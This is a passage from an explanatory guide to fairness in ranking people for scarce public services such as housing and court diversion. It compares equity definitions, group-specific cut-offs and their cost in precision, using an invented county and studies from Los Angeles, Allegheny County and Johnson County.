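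The team also gave the office the option of setting reach in proportion to base rates. With reach of 0.66% for White people, the targets were 1.04% for Black people and 0.80% for Hispanic people. If a programme works equally well for everyone, equal reach lowers returns to court by the same percentage in every group, so a group with 1.6 times the base rate of another would stay at 1.6 times. Proportional reach would narrow that ratio, but very slowly, because reach is only around 1%.

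Proportional reach depends on accurate recorded base rates. Heavy policing can inflate a group's base rate in court data, which in this programme would bring that group more help. If members of a group avoid shelters, homelessness data may understate the group's base rate, and the rule would then set its target too low.

### Equal help or equal outcomes

Groups that get help at equal rates can still fare differently afterwards. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 report by the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which found that Black people made up 9% of the county's population and 40% of its homeless population. Racial groups received housing at equal rates, which meets one definition of fairness in the table, but Black people in permanent supportive housing returned to homelessness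 more often than others, which fails another.

*Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* works out when an allocation can satisfy both. Let s be the share of each group that gets help, r a group's average risk without help, and b the average reduction in risk among those helped. After help, the group's risk is r − sb. If group 2 starts with the higher risk, equal selection rates and equal outcomes can hold together only if

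s × (b₂ − b₁) = r₂ − r₁

The paper uses the average benefit over the whole group for b, which is the same thing if the agency chooses at random within each group.

Suppose that 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 would return to homelessness without help, and that the agency can house a quarter of each group. Equal outcomes require 0.25 × (b₂ − b₁) = 0.20, so housing would have to cut risk by 80 percentage points more in group 2 than in group 1. This is impossible if the agency selects people at random, because the average risk in group 2 is only 60%. The agency would have to house at least a third of each group. At exactly a third, outcomes would be equal only if housing always worked in group 2 and never made a difference in group 1.

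Comparing people with the same risk score usually leaves unequal outcomes too, although it might be a fairer comparison because many agencies give priority by score. Suppose the two groups' overall risks are still 40% and 60%, and there are only two scores: low, with a 25% risk, and high, with a 75% risk. In group 1, 30% of people have the high score, and in group 2, 70% do. An agency that treats everyone with the same score alike narrows the gap most by helping everyone with a high score and nobody with a low one. Outcomes then become equal only if help cuts the high risk by 50 percentage points, to 25%. With a smaller effect, group 2 still does worse because more of its members started with a high score.

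An agency can get closer to equal outcomes by also considering how much each person would benefit, and closest by using group membership, where the law allows it. The paper proves that equal outcomes are then possible if helping everyone in the worse-off group would lower its average risk by at least the original gap between the groups. This condition does not account for the number of places. In the invented county, the gap is 1.3 percentage points (4% in B against 2.7% in A). If help worked half the time, helping everyone in B would lower its risk by 2 points, enough to meet the condition. But giving all 160 places to B would lower its risk only to 3.3%, and the county would need about 590 places to close the gap.

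These results assume that help never raises anyone's expected risk and that the agency can choose who gets help but can't improve the help itself. The second assumption matters more in practice. If Black tenants in Los Angeles return to homelessness because of what happens after they move in, better support for tenants could narrow the gap without taking a place from anyone.

Tang and colleagues designed one allocation rule to equalize housing rates by race and another to equalize outcomes. Johnston and colleagues showed results from both rules to the 13 policymakers, who disagreed about which they preferred. One worried that if the system had given little to Latino and Asian people in the past, a model trained on past outcomes would continue to underserve them. Another objected to equal housing rates because not everyone needs permanent supportive housing.

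An agency also has to decide at which stage to check for equality. In Los Angeles, caseworkers have described Black clients who were recommended for a unit but never moved in because no landlord would accept them. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* therefore defines a separate requirement, equalised faithfulness, under which people in every group are equally likely to receive what the agency recommended. Groups can be selected at equal rates and still differ widely on this measure.

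### Improvement and regret

When a system offers several services, even "equal benefit" has more than one meaning. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, compare two. Improvement is how much better a household does than it would with the service that suits it least. Regret is how much worse it does than it would with the service that suits it best. For any household,

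improvement + regret = result with the best service − result with the worst service

The right-hand side is the most that the choice of service can do for that household. If it is larger on average in one group than in another, no allocation can give the two groups both equal improvement and equal regret. Suppose the choice of service can change a single adult's chance of staying housed by up to 7 percentage points and a family's by up to 4. If the adult gets a service worth 4 of the 7 points and the family gets one worth 3 of the 4, the adult's improvement is larger (4 points against 3), but so is the adult's regret (3 points against 1).

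Mashiat and colleagues found this pattern in real assignments. They used records of 3,375 households that received emergency shelter, transitional housing or rapid rehousing (a rental unit for about six months) in an American metropolitan area between 2007 and 2014. They measured benefit as the estimated probability that a household would not return to the homeless system within two years, using Kube and colleagues' model. The gap between the best and worst service averaged 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 for those with children.

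| Comparison | Favoured by improvement | Favoured by regret |
|---|---|---|
| With or without children | Without children, by 1.3 points | With children, by 1.6 points |
| Black or White men | Black men, by 2 points | White men, by 0.9 points |

The two measures also gave different results for households with and without a disability. Among people under 25, those with and without a disability had equal improvement but unequal regret.

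The differences are small, and they are estimated from records in which staff chose the services. But the conflict is mathematical, and better data would remove it only if the groups proved to have the same amount at stake. Using ratios instead of differences can also change which group appears to be favoured. Raising one household's chance of staying housed from 20% to 30% is a smaller gain in points than raising another's from 60% to 75%, but a larger proportional gain. In a simulation by Mashiat and colleagues, even a random allocation favoured one group when measured by improvement and the other when measured by regret, and switching from differences to ratios reversed both results.

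In another of their simulations, two groups had the same average benefit from each service, but benefits varied more from person to person in one of them. The allocation that maximised total benefit gave 65% of that group their best service, compared with 46% of the other, because the largest individual gains were in the group with more variation.

Improvement over no help seems the more useful measure when most applicants will never get the service, because an agency can hardly promise everyone their best option. Regret is more informative when everyone gets something and the dispute is about who gets the better programme.

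### Which groups to compare

Baumann and colleagues recommend comparing socially salient groups, such as those defined by race or gender, when membership plausibly affects the prediction or the outcome. Vajiac and colleagues compared groups by race and gender in their study of rental assistance in Allegheny County, but they found the largest gap between people who had been homeless before and people who had not. An agency that checks only legally protected groups would miss a gap like this. Kuppler and colleagues see no reason to limit the comparison to protected groups, since a person with little education has as much right to an accurate prediction as anyone else.

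Some characteristics determine which places a person can take. Allegheny County has separate units for families and single adults, so a gap between them may come from the supply of units rather than the ranking. Age can have the same effect, because some housing in Los Angeles is only for older people or for those aged 18 to 24. Neighbourhood matters too. Los Angeles County has eight service areas, and policymakers told Johnston and colleagues that a person's options depend heavily on the area, since some areas build no housing. If racial groups live in different areas, selection can be equal within every area and still unequal across the county. Comparing income groups is less useful in a programme that admits only poor households, but it would matter in one open to all tenants.

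Checking race and gender separately can hide gaps between groups defined by both. Suppose that 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 White women and 100 White men will become homeless, and that a list reaches 10, 30, 30 and 10 of them, respectively. The list reaches 20% of each race and 20% of each gender, but only 10% of Black women and White men, compared with 30% of Black men and White women. The homeless services data contain large differences of this kind. For example, transitional housing was the best service for 95% of Black men but only 46% of Black women, partly because women were more likely to have children with them.

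Combining characteristics soon produces groups too small to measure. Five racial categories, two genders, four age bands and two family types make 80 groups, but only about 75 people in a typical Allegheny cohort become homeless. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) tests 38 characteristics one at a time in data on 13,940 homeless households and requires at least 50 households in every subgroup. Fifty households may be enough for an average over all households, but they are too few for measuring reach when need is rare. With Allegheny's base rate of 2%, a group of 50 tenants would include one person who becomes homeless, so measured reach would be either 0% or 100%.

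Even a comparison of two large groups is uncertain when it uses a single month of data. About 30 of the 75 people in the Allegheny cohort are not Black. If true reach among them were 20%, chance alone would typically move the measured figure about 7 percentage points up or down. Pooling many cohorts reduces this noise, and Vajiac and colleagues did this by averaging their ratios over time. Merging small groups also reduces it, but can hide differences between them.

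Records of group membership are often incomplete. Vajiac and colleagues compared only men and women because the county's data on non-binary and transgender people were poor. The Los Angeles City Attorney's system stored race and ethnicity in a single field, and Hispanic people and people whose race was unknown were both under-represented on the list of 150. Leaving people whose group is unknown out of the check can make a list look fairer than it is. Suppose a list reaches 40 of 160 people in need in each of two groups, and 2 of another 40 whose group was not recorded. The list appears to reach 25% of each group, but if all 40 belong to the second group, it reaches only 42 of 200 people in that group, or 21%. An agency can assign the unknown cases to each group in turn and recalculate to see how much the result could change.

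A recorded category can also be too broad. One policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that the Los Angeles database does not necessarily record the exact disability, so a man with a prosthetic leg and a man with schizophrenia may look the same in the data. A service could then reach disabled people at the same rate as other people, yet reach only a very small share of people with severe mental illness. The same policymaker warned that clients of agencies that do not value the database could miss out if a model set the priorities, and others called the data "messy" and often inaccurate. These clients may therefore be a disadvantaged group too. An agency could check this by comparing reach between the organisations that enter the records.

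## Build the requirement into the ranking

An agency that has decided what to equalise, and between which groups, still needs a rule that turns risk scores into a list of k names. The rule follows from treating the task as an optimisation problem. Let pᵢ be the risk score of household i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the household gets a place and 0 if it does not. When scores are calibrated within groups, the scores of the selected households add up to the expected number of correct selections. With equal reach as the requirement, the problem is:

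maximise Σ pᵢxᵢ

subject to Σ xᵢ = k

and reach in A = reach in B

A group's reach is the sum of pᵢxᵢ over that group, divided by the number of households in the group that will lose their homes. An agency that prefers another definition needs to change only the last line.

### Why each group gets its own cut-off

Under equal selection rates, each group's size determines its number of places. In the invented county, A gets 96 of the 160 places and B gets 64. The county then finds the most households in need by selecting the 96 highest-scoring households in A and the 64 highest-scoring in B, so each group has its own cut-off score.

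Equal reach needs one more step, because replacing one household in A with a riskier one also changes A's reach. Suppose a list includes five A households with a 30% risk and leaves out three with a 50% risk. Each set accounts for 1.5 expected correct selections, so replacing the five with the three keeps A's reach the same and frees two places. After enough such swaps, the county can divide the free places so that reach rises equally in both groups, which means the first list wasn't the best one. The same argument rules out any list that skips a higher-risk household for a lower-risk one in the same group, so the best list includes each group's households from the top score down to a cut-off.

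*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* proves this result for equal selection rates and for equal false positive rates, the latter of which matter more in punitive decisions. The result still holds when the agency must select a set number of people or allows a small gap between groups. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend it to every degree of partial equality and to other principles, such as doing the best for the worst-off group. They also show that the best achievable trade-off depends on how risk is distributed within each group, not on the technique used to build the system. The table of risk bands is therefore enough to work out the invented county's best list under each requirement.

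*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) shows that under equal precision, the best rule can be an upper cut-off, which selects the lower-risk members of one group and skips the higher-risk ones. Suppose that no household in B had a risk above 30%. If both groups were to get places, A's selected households could not average more than 30% either. With just 160 places, the county could stay within that limit only by passing over some of A's households at 50% risk for others at lower risk.

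Wilms and Heitz also find upper cut-offs when a service benefits people who need it and harms those who don't, and the agency wants the average benefit to be equal. Their example is a life-saving treatment with severe side effects. An agency can refuse to use upper cut-offs, but it may then make fewer correct selections for the same degree of equality.

### The price of the requirement

The standard way to solve a problem like this is to replace each constraint with a price, called a Lagrange multiplier. Let μ be the price of a place and λ the price of the gap in reach, both measured in correct selections. In the invented county, 160 households in each group will lose their homes, so the county gives a household a place if:

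in A: p × (1 − λ ÷ 160) > μ

in B: p × (1 + λ ÷ 160) > μ

The requirement lowers every score in A and raises every score in B by fixed proportions, which has the same effect as raising the cut-off for A and lowering it for B.

With equal reach, the last places go to households at 50% in A and at 30% in B. Both must be exactly on the borderline, so 0.5 × (1 − λ ÷ 160) and 0.3 × (1 + λ ÷ 160) both equal μ, which gives λ = 40 and μ = 0.375.

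The first number is how many correct selections the county gives up to close a gap in reach of 100 percentage points. It is 40, or 0.4 per point, so closing the county's 25-point gap means giving up 10 correct selections. The rate per point also shows which weight on the gap would lead to the same decision. A county that values each point at 0.2 correct selections should keep the original list, and one that values it at 0.5 should choose equal reach. The second number, μ, is the value of an extra place. Dividing that place between the groups so that reach stayed equal would add 0.375 correct selections.

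Under equal selection rates, λ shifts the cut-off instead of multiplying the score. A household in A needs a score above μ + λ ÷ 6,000, and one in B needs a score above μ − λ ÷ 4,000, where 6,000 and 4,000 are the group sizes. Closing the gap in selection rates by one percentage point loses 4.8 correct selections. This is far more per point than 0.4, but the original selection rates, 2% and 1%, are only one point apart, so the total loss is also 4.8.

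### The solutions for the invented county

The table shows the best list under each requirement. The last row keeps all of A's original places and adds places for B until reach is equal.

| Requirement | Places for A | Places for B | Correct selections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Equal selection rates | 96 | 64 | 75 | 47% |
| B's reach at least 0.8 of A's | 80 | 80 | 72 | 45% |
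| Equal reach | 70 | 90 | 70 | 43.75% |
| Reach in proportion to base rate | 53 | 107 | 67 | 42% |
| Equal reach with added places | 120 | 173 | 120 | 41% |

Requiring equal reach moves 50 places from households in A with a 50% risk to households in B with a 30% risk. Without help, 25 of the households in A would have lost their homes, compared with 15 in B, so the program reaches 10 fewer households that would have lost their homes. Allowing B's reach to fall to 80% of A's reduces that loss by only two.

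The last row needs about 293 places in all, almost twice the original number. Its precision is lower because any list of 293 would have to include households at 30%, with or without an equity requirement. The best list of that size without the requirement would also find 120 households in need, so with enough money for 293 places, the county could have equal reach without losing any correct selections.

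These losses also depend on the scores being right. If B's households scored at 30% really faced a 50% risk, moving the 50 places would cause no loss.

The equal reach list also needs a tiebreaker, either a lottery or a second criterion, because A has 120 households with a score of exactly 50% and only 70 places for them. Real scores can tie too, particularly on a scale as short as Allegheny County's 1 to 10. Breaking ties without regard to group can change how many places each group gets, so the county should set the group totals first and then draw lots within each group.

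### The recall-balancing procedure

The formulas above treat each score as the true risk. Rodolfa and colleagues used a more practical method for the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, based on what actually happened to people the model had scored in the past. For equal reach, it works as follows:

1. Take the most recent period for which the outcomes are known, and score everyone as the model would have scored them at the start.
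2. In each group, count the people who went on to suffer the outcome.
3. Sort each group from the highest score to the lowest, breaking ties at random.
4. Go down each group's list and record, at every name, how many people the list now includes and what share of the group's need it has reached.
5. Merge the lists in order of the reach recorded at each name, lowest first, and stop after k names.
6. Count the names from each group. These counts are the groups' shares of the places in the next round.
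7. Score the people who are eligible now, and fill each group's places from the top of its list.

In the invented county, the merged list first takes equal numbers from A and B, because both groups have households at 50% risk. After 40 from each, reach is 12.5% in both groups, and B has no more households at that risk. Each further place then adds less reach in B than in A, so B gets five places for every three in A to keep reach equal. Of the last 80 places, 50 go to B and 30 to A, for totals of 90 in B and 70 in A.

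To make reach proportional to base rates, the agency picks a reference group and divides each other group's base rate by the reference group's. It then raises the reference group's target reach in small steps until the list is full. At each step, a group with 1.5 times the reference base rate gets 1.5 times the target reach.

The procedure requires the model to rank people sensibly within each group and the next round to resemble the last one. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the procedure counts recorded outcomes. If the label misses some kinds of need, the procedure will miss them too.

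The Los Angeles results show how much the choice of target can matter. Hispanic people were under-represented on the original list of 150, and both targets gave them many more places. But equal reach gave Black people fewer places than the original list did, while proportional reach kept their number closer to the original. To meet the target without taking places from anyone, the office would have had to expand the list to 218 people for equal reach or 228 for proportional reach.

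### Other ways to reduce the gap

Group cut-offs adjust the list after the model produces its scores. An agency can also intervene earlier, by changing the training data, the training method or the choice of model. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared these approaches in four settings: Johnson County's mental health outreach, housing inspections in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador, and requests for classroom funding on the website DonorsChoose. In each setting, the model picked a fixed number of people, buildings or projects. Without any adjustment, reach differed between groups by 30% to 100%.

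| Method | Effect on the gap in reach |
|---|---|
| Leave group membership out of the data | Narrower in two settings, unchanged in one, slightly wider in Johnson County |
| Rebalance the training data | Narrower in two settings with some versions, never removed in San Jose or Johnson County |
| Constrain the training | Slightly narrower in three settings, wider in El Salvador |
| Choose a fairer model | Removed on DonorsChoose with a large loss of precision, not removed in San Jose or Johnson County |
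| Separate models with group cut-offs | Narrower in all four settings |
| Group cut-offs alone | Narrower in all four settings and removed in most |

The training constraint failed for a reason that applies to many such methods. It adds a fairness condition when the model is fitted, but the condition applies to people the model classifies as more likely than not to suffer the outcome. An agency with k places then uses a different cutoff to select people.

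If the invented county had 720 places and used a single cut-off, with a lottery among the households at 10%, reach would be 57.5% in both groups, and a model tested with that many places would pass. With 160 places, the same scores leave a gap of 25 percentage points between the groups. Lamba and colleagues knew of no training method that equalised reach among the top k, so their result does not rule out that one could work.

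To choose among models, the agency trains many versions and picks one that is both accurate and fair, which works only if there happens to be one. The two rental assistance models in Allegheny County were equally accurate, so the county could choose on equity alone. In the DonorsChoose data, removing the gap this way reduced the model's precision by nearly half. In Johnson County, one group still had 1.27 times the reach of the other even after a large loss of precision.

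Separate models for each group can account for facts that may predict different things in different groups, but the models' scores are not directly comparable, so Lamba and colleagues still needed group cut-offs to combine them. In a preliminary test with a single cut-off, the combined models were no fairer or more accurate than the original. The group cut-offs therefore seem to explain most of any gain in fairness. In San Jose, which had the smallest data set, separate models also reduced precision and reversed the gap. An agency with small groups has good reason to train one model on everyone.

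Some methods have the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each group on the original scores. One replaces each person's score with their rank within their own group, so that someone riskier than 90% of group A gets the same new score as someone riskier than 90% of group B. A single cut-off on the new scores then selects the same share of each group.

#### Reserved places and fairer formulas

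An agency can also reserve places for a group. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) expresses this as a minimum and a maximum number of places for each group. In the invented county, reserving 90 places for B would produce the equal reach list, while reserving 40 would change nothing because B already gets 40. Reserves are easy to explain, but they fix the number of places, so the agency has to recalculate them when need changes. The agency can also set reserves for combined groups, such as a minimum for Black women.

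Cai's main proposal is to change the scoring formula for everyone until the top k meets these limits. In his example, a college gives equal weight to school grades and test scores and admits the top 500 applicants. This list has 150 women and 30 Black students, but the college wants at least 200 and 50. Weights of 54% for grades and 46% for test scores might be enough, or the college may have to use 60% and 40%.

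Allegheny County's housing score is also a weighted sum, and its new weights happened to reduce women's share of the top scores. Cai's method would deliberately choose weights to change a group's share. It measures the resulting loss by adding up the selected people's scores under the original formula and comparing the total with the original list's total.

A fairer formula applies one standard to everybody, but there may be no acceptable set of weights that meets every limit. Finding one can be computationally very hard when there are many groups, even if the formula has only two factors, partly because of ties. New weights also change the order of people within each group as well as between groups. If the original scores were accurate, some people will lose their places to lower-risk members of their own group, which group cut-offs avoid.

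#### A single cut-off under a hard limit

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, also keep one cut-off for everyone, because they consider group cut-offs unlawful in fields such as hiring and lending. They choose the cut-off that minimises

α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate + γ × gap in reach

where α, β and γ are weights set by the agency. If more people pass this cut-off than the service can help, the method raises it until the number fits.

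They tested the method on data about income, reoffending and diabetes, mostly with room for 25% of people. The capacity limit decided the cut-off in 80.8% of 9,000 tests. In those tests, the equity weight γ had no effect, because one cut-off and a fixed number of places allow only one list, apart from ties. When the service was full, reach still differed between groups by 25 percentage points in the income data and 32 points in the reoffending data.

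The weight can matter when the chosen cut-off leaves some places empty, but it may then narrow the gap by levelling down. In the reoffending data, raising γ from 0.5 to 3 narrowed the average gap by 16% but also cut average reach by 19%. Reach fell because the service selected fewer people, which is the only way it can fall with a single cut-off. An agency that fills every place and wants a smaller gap has to change the scores or treat the groups separately.

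Singh and colleagues also report that standard fairness rules performed no better than random selection, or worse. But their version of equal selection rates selected only 0.9% to 17% of people when there was room for 25%, so much of its poor reach came from unfilled places. In the invented county, equal selection rates with every place filled keep 75 of the 80 correct selections.

### Priority queues for people who arrive over time

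A ranked list suits a service that chooses everyone at once, but in Los Angeles people ask for housing throughout the year and units become free one at a time. Tang and colleagues therefore designed a system with one queue for each type of housing. Their model estimates each person's chance of staying out of homelessness with each type and with none. Each type also has a penalty, calculated from past data, which is high if many people would benefit from that type and few units are available. A person joins the queue where their estimated chance minus the penalty is highest, and each unit goes to whoever has waited longest in its queue.

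Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of staying out of homelessness without housing, 60% with a short-term rental subsidy and 75% with permanent supportive housing. If the algorithm subtracts 0, 4 and 22 points from these chances, her scores are 50, 56 and 53, so she joins the queue for the subsidy. Supportive housing would help her more, but other people would gain even more from the unit.

Equity requirements change this calculation in the same two ways as in the invented county. To equalise housing rates, the system adjusts the price for each group. If the woman's group gets too little supportive housing and the system lowers the group's price for it by 5 points, her result for that option rises to 58 and she joins that queue instead. To equalise outcomes, the system multiplies the estimated chances by a factor for each group. A group with worse outcomes gets a factor above 1, which enlarges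 the differences between options, so its members qualify more easily for expensive housing.

Tang and colleagues tested the queues on records of 63,764 people assessed between 2015 and 2019. They set the prices on the first three years of data and tested them on the last two. Success meant having no further contact with shelters or street outreach for two years. Two of the rules gave priority to minority groups by requiring that they do at least as well as White people in either housing rates or outcomes.

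| Rule | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| Actual assignments | 59.46% |
| Queues without an equity requirement | 62.53% |
| Queues with minority priority in housing | 62.51% |
| Queues with minority priority in outcomes | 62.53% |

The queues would have helped about 500 more people a year leave homelessness, and adding the equity requirements barely reduced that number. Without a requirement, Black people received slightly less supportive housing than White people, and the priority rule for housing corrected this in the test period. The rule for outcomes had less disparity to correct, because minority groups already did at least as well as White people under both the actual assignments and the basic queues. Its small effect on the total is therefore weak evidence about how much requiring equal outcomes would reduce the total elsewhere.

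All these success rates are predictions, since nobody can observe how the same people would have fared in different housing. They also assume that the records, which some Los Angeles policymakers distrust, contain everything relevant that caseworkers considered when they assigned housing.

Tang and colleagues wanted people with the same records to get the same recommendation no matter when they arrive, which matching people in batches cannot guarantee. But in the versions with equity requirements, those records include race, so two people who differ only in race can end up in different queues.

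### The objection that people at equal risk are treated differently

Group cut-offs have the same consequence. In the invented county, equal reach refuses 50 A households at 50% and accepts 50 B households at 30%. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* says that a single cut-off satisfies an important idea of equality, that everyone faces the same standard regardless of race. A refused household in A could reasonably say that it would have been accepted if it belonged to B.

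Rodolfa and colleagues reply that any method that gives up accuracy for equity will deny some high-risk household a place. Suppose the county has a second model that is less accurate but gives equal reach with a single cut-off. A household that scores 50% on the more accurate model might score 20% on this one and lose its place. Even if the second model is calibrated, the county had information showing that this household was at high risk and chose not to use it. Group cut-offs involve the same trade-off, but here the household is unlikely to find out.

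*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) supports this reply. It examines models that use group membership during training but not when making decisions. If other facts about a person correlate with group membership, these models treat the groups differently through those facts. They also discriminate between members of the same group, and they generally lose more accuracy for the same degree of equality than models that also use group membership when making decisions.

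*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of an admissions model for a graduate programme in computer science. The model could not use gender, so it favoured applicants in subfields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This disadvantaged applicants in machine learning, including any women. A housing model could use neighbourhoods in a similar way, helping A households that live near B households and passing over B households that live elsewhere.

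Wilms and Heitz found that an existing algorithm imitated group cut-offs more closely. The algorithm balances accuracy against equal selection rates, and they tested it on census data on income, without access to the protected characteristic. When they set the gap in selection rates to five percentage points, the algorithm in effect applied a lower cut-off to one group and a higher one to the other. These cut-offs were blurred, and the results were less accurate than with explicit ones. This is a single example, though the theory gives some reason to expect the same from other algorithms that search for the best trade-off.

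The reply works against an agency that rejects group cut-offs but is willing to choose a fairer, less accurate model. It doesn't work against someone who rejects both and would accept a reach of 37.5% in A and 12.5% in B as the result of treating equal risks equally. The methods also still differ, because a group cut-off uses a person's group directly in the decision, which matters in law and may matter to the people refused. But explicit cut-offs let the county count the households that lost their places and explain why.

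More money doesn't fully remove the objection either. With 293 places, every household at 50% gets help, but 133 of B's 160 households at 30% also get places while none of A's 80 do. A lottery among all 240 households at 30% would give each the same chance and find just as many households in need, but reach would be about 46% in A and 29% in B.

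## Measure what the requirement costs in precision and reach

In the invented county, equal reach costs 10 of the 80 correct selections. Researchers call this loss the price of fairness, and state it as a difference (10 households) or a ratio (12.5% of the correct selections). With a fixed number of places, the loss in precision is:

share of places that move × difference in risk between those who lose places and those who gain them

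In the county, 50 of the 160 places (31%) move, and the difference in risk is 20 percentage points. Precision therefore falls by 6.25 points, from 50% to 43.75%, and overall reach falls in proportion, from 25% to 22%.

An agency doesn't know anyone's true risk, so it has to use past records to estimate how much precision and reach it would lose under the equity requirement. A careless test can give the wrong answer.

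### Set the cut-offs on one period and test them on the next

If an agency sets group cut-offs using last year's outcomes and then measures reach on the same outcomes, it will always find equal reach, because it chose the cut-offs to produce that result. A sound test applies the cut-offs to people from a later period. In a study of four public programmes, Rodolfa and colleagues did this with three cohorts, each made up of everyone eligible on a certain date. They trained many models on the earliest cohort. On the middle cohort, they chose a model and used the recall-balancing procedure to calculate how many places each group needed. They then retrained the model on data up to the middle cohort, drew up a list from the latest cohort with those group totals, and counted how many people on it had suffered the outcome. They repeated the test with all three cohorts moved forward to see how much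 the results varied over time.

The gap between cohorts must be at least as long as the outcome takes to observe. In Johnson County the outcome is a jail booking within 12 months. When the county draws up a list in April 2018, it has complete outcomes only for people who were eligible in April 2017 or earlier. A test that set the cut-offs on an October 2017 cohort would use bookings up to October 2018, including six months of bookings that had not yet happened when the county drew up the list.

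The test carries forward each group's number of places, not its cut-off score. Scores drift over time, as Lamba and colleagues point out, so last year's cut-offs could select more or fewer people than the programme can help.

Group totals can also go out of date. Suppose the invented county sets its totals, 70 places for A and 90 for B, on one year's data. The next year A is unchanged, but 40 of B's households have moved from a 30% risk to 50%. The old totals now give a reach of 22% in A and 26% in B. There are now 200 households at 50% risk for the 160 places, so a list without the requirement would have 80 correct selections. The list with the old totals has 78, a loss of 2 instead of the 10 the county expected.

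For each period, the agency should report precision and each group's reach, with and without the requirement, and the number of people behind each figure. It should show the spread across periods as well as the average. If B's reach is 0.7 times A's in one period and 1.3 times A's in the next, the average ratio is 1, although reach was unequal in both periods.

### The options for the Los Angeles City Attorney

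Prosecutors in the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office often handled a returning person's case without considering the earlier ones, because caseloads were heavy and records were poorly linked. The office set up a Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion unit to change this by preparing social service plans in advance. Of the 150 people the model listed as likely to return, 109 did so within six months, a precision of 72.7%. But the list under-selected Hispanic people, so Rodolfa and colleagues gave the office several options.

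| Option | Places | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original list | 150 | Precision of 72.7%, with Hispanic people under-selected |
| Add places until reach is equal | 218 | Nobody loses a place, but staff prepare 68 more plans |
| Add places until reach is proportional to base rates | 228 | Nobody loses a place, but staff prepare 78 more plans |
| Redistribute the existing places | 150 | Precision of 70.7%, and some people lose places |

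Expanding the list would have increased the unit's work by 45% or 52%. Redistributing the places required no extra staff but reduced the number of correct selections from 109 to 106, so three more people would come back to court with no plan ready for them. That loss seems small next to the disparity that redistribution would correct, though those three people could have had help.

The estimate of three people is uncertain. The study appears to have set the cut-offs and counted the correct selections on the same period, so it doesn't show whether the redistributed list would still have been equal, or as precise, six months later. If redistribution replaced 30 of the 150 names, chance alone would typically change the difference between the two lists by three or four correct selections, so the true loss could be zero or twice the estimate.

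The reach figures that prompted the correction are also based on few people. The 109 correct selections were split between several groups, and in a group with 20 of them, chance would typically change the count by four or five, which is more than a fifth. The highest reach in any group was only 1.23 times the reach among White people, and that gap could easily disappear in the next period. The shortfall for Hispanic people was larger, but the office would still have needed to check it in other periods before basing a rule on it.

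There is no clear evidence that the office ever used the list. In January 2020 it was still exploring whether to deploy the system. A month later, *Equitable Algorithms*, Ghani's (2020) testimony to a US House of Representatives task force, called the work "preliminary" and described its potential rather than any results in use. In April 2024 the office reported to the city council on its outreach and diversion programmes in *Existing Programs and Data Within the Office of the City Attorney* (Los Angeles City Attorney, 2024). None of the report's 15 entries mentions a predictive list. The closest programme, LA DOOR, seeks people out by place, sending a team to areas with high levels of homelessness, drug use and mental illness. The report is indirect evidence because it describes whole programmes, and staff could have used a list within one of them without the report mentioning it.

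### Four programmes tested on later data

The Los Angeles study covered one programme, so Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the exercise in four other settings, this time testing on later cohorts. Three were projects with government agencies. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose so that other researchers could reproduce the analysis. The team required equal reach in each setting.

| Setting and outcome | Places | Base rate | Groups compared | Test cohorts | p-value for the change in precision |
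|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County: jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | White and non-White people | 10 | 0.84 |
| San Jose: housing violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Buildings in areas with a median income above and below $55,000 | 9 | 0.47 |
| El Salvador: student does not return next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others | 5 | 0.71 |
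| DonorsChoose: project not funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils | 10 | 0.83 |

Without the requirement, every setting had a considerable gap. In Johnson County, reach was 50% higher among White people than among non-White people. In San Jose, the model favoured buildings in higher-income areas. The largest gap, up to 250%, was in El Salvador, but that setting had only five test cohorts, one of which had little initial disparity. Lamba and colleagues found gaps of 30% to 100% on the same four problems, so the size of the starting gap is uncertain.

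Group cut-offs made reach much more equal in all four settings, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point in each. One percentage point equals 5 people on Johnson County's list, 10 projects on DonorsChoose or 100 students in El Salvador.

An agency can compare this loss of precision with what it gains from using a model. In Johnson County, the model was 4.8 times as precise as random selection, which implies a precision of about 58%. It was 12% more precise than ranking people by their jail bookings in the previous year, which implies about 51% for that rule. The county would therefore lose at most one of the roughly six percentage points it gained from the model. In San Jose, the model was 30% more precise than the city's existing system for prioritising inspections, so the adjusted list should still be much more precise than that system.

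The researchers also tested every model they had trained for Johnson County on a single cohort, with outcomes from April 2018 to April 2019. The adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. For a typical model, the adjusted list had up to about four more or four fewer correct selections than the original. This is a useful check that the result doesn't depend on a single model, but all the models selected from the same people, so it provides little evidence about other years. All of the unadjusted models had significant gaps in reach, so the county could not have achieved equal reach just by choosing a different model.

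#### Small groups

When the researchers divided Johnson County's population into White, Black and Hispanic people, the adjustment worked less consistently for Hispanic people, the smallest group. Reach among White people had been 40% to 100% higher than among Black people, depending on the cohort, and the adjustment brought that ratio close to 1. The White-to-Hispanic ratio also improved but varied much more over time.

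Hispanic people made up about 11% of each cohort. The county has about 8,000 eligible people, so if their base rate is also 12%, only about 105 Hispanic people would return to jail in a year. The list reaches about 30% of everyone who returns. Even if its true reach among Hispanic people were the same, chance would typically move the measured figure by four or five points, enough to make an equal list look unequal or hide a real gap.

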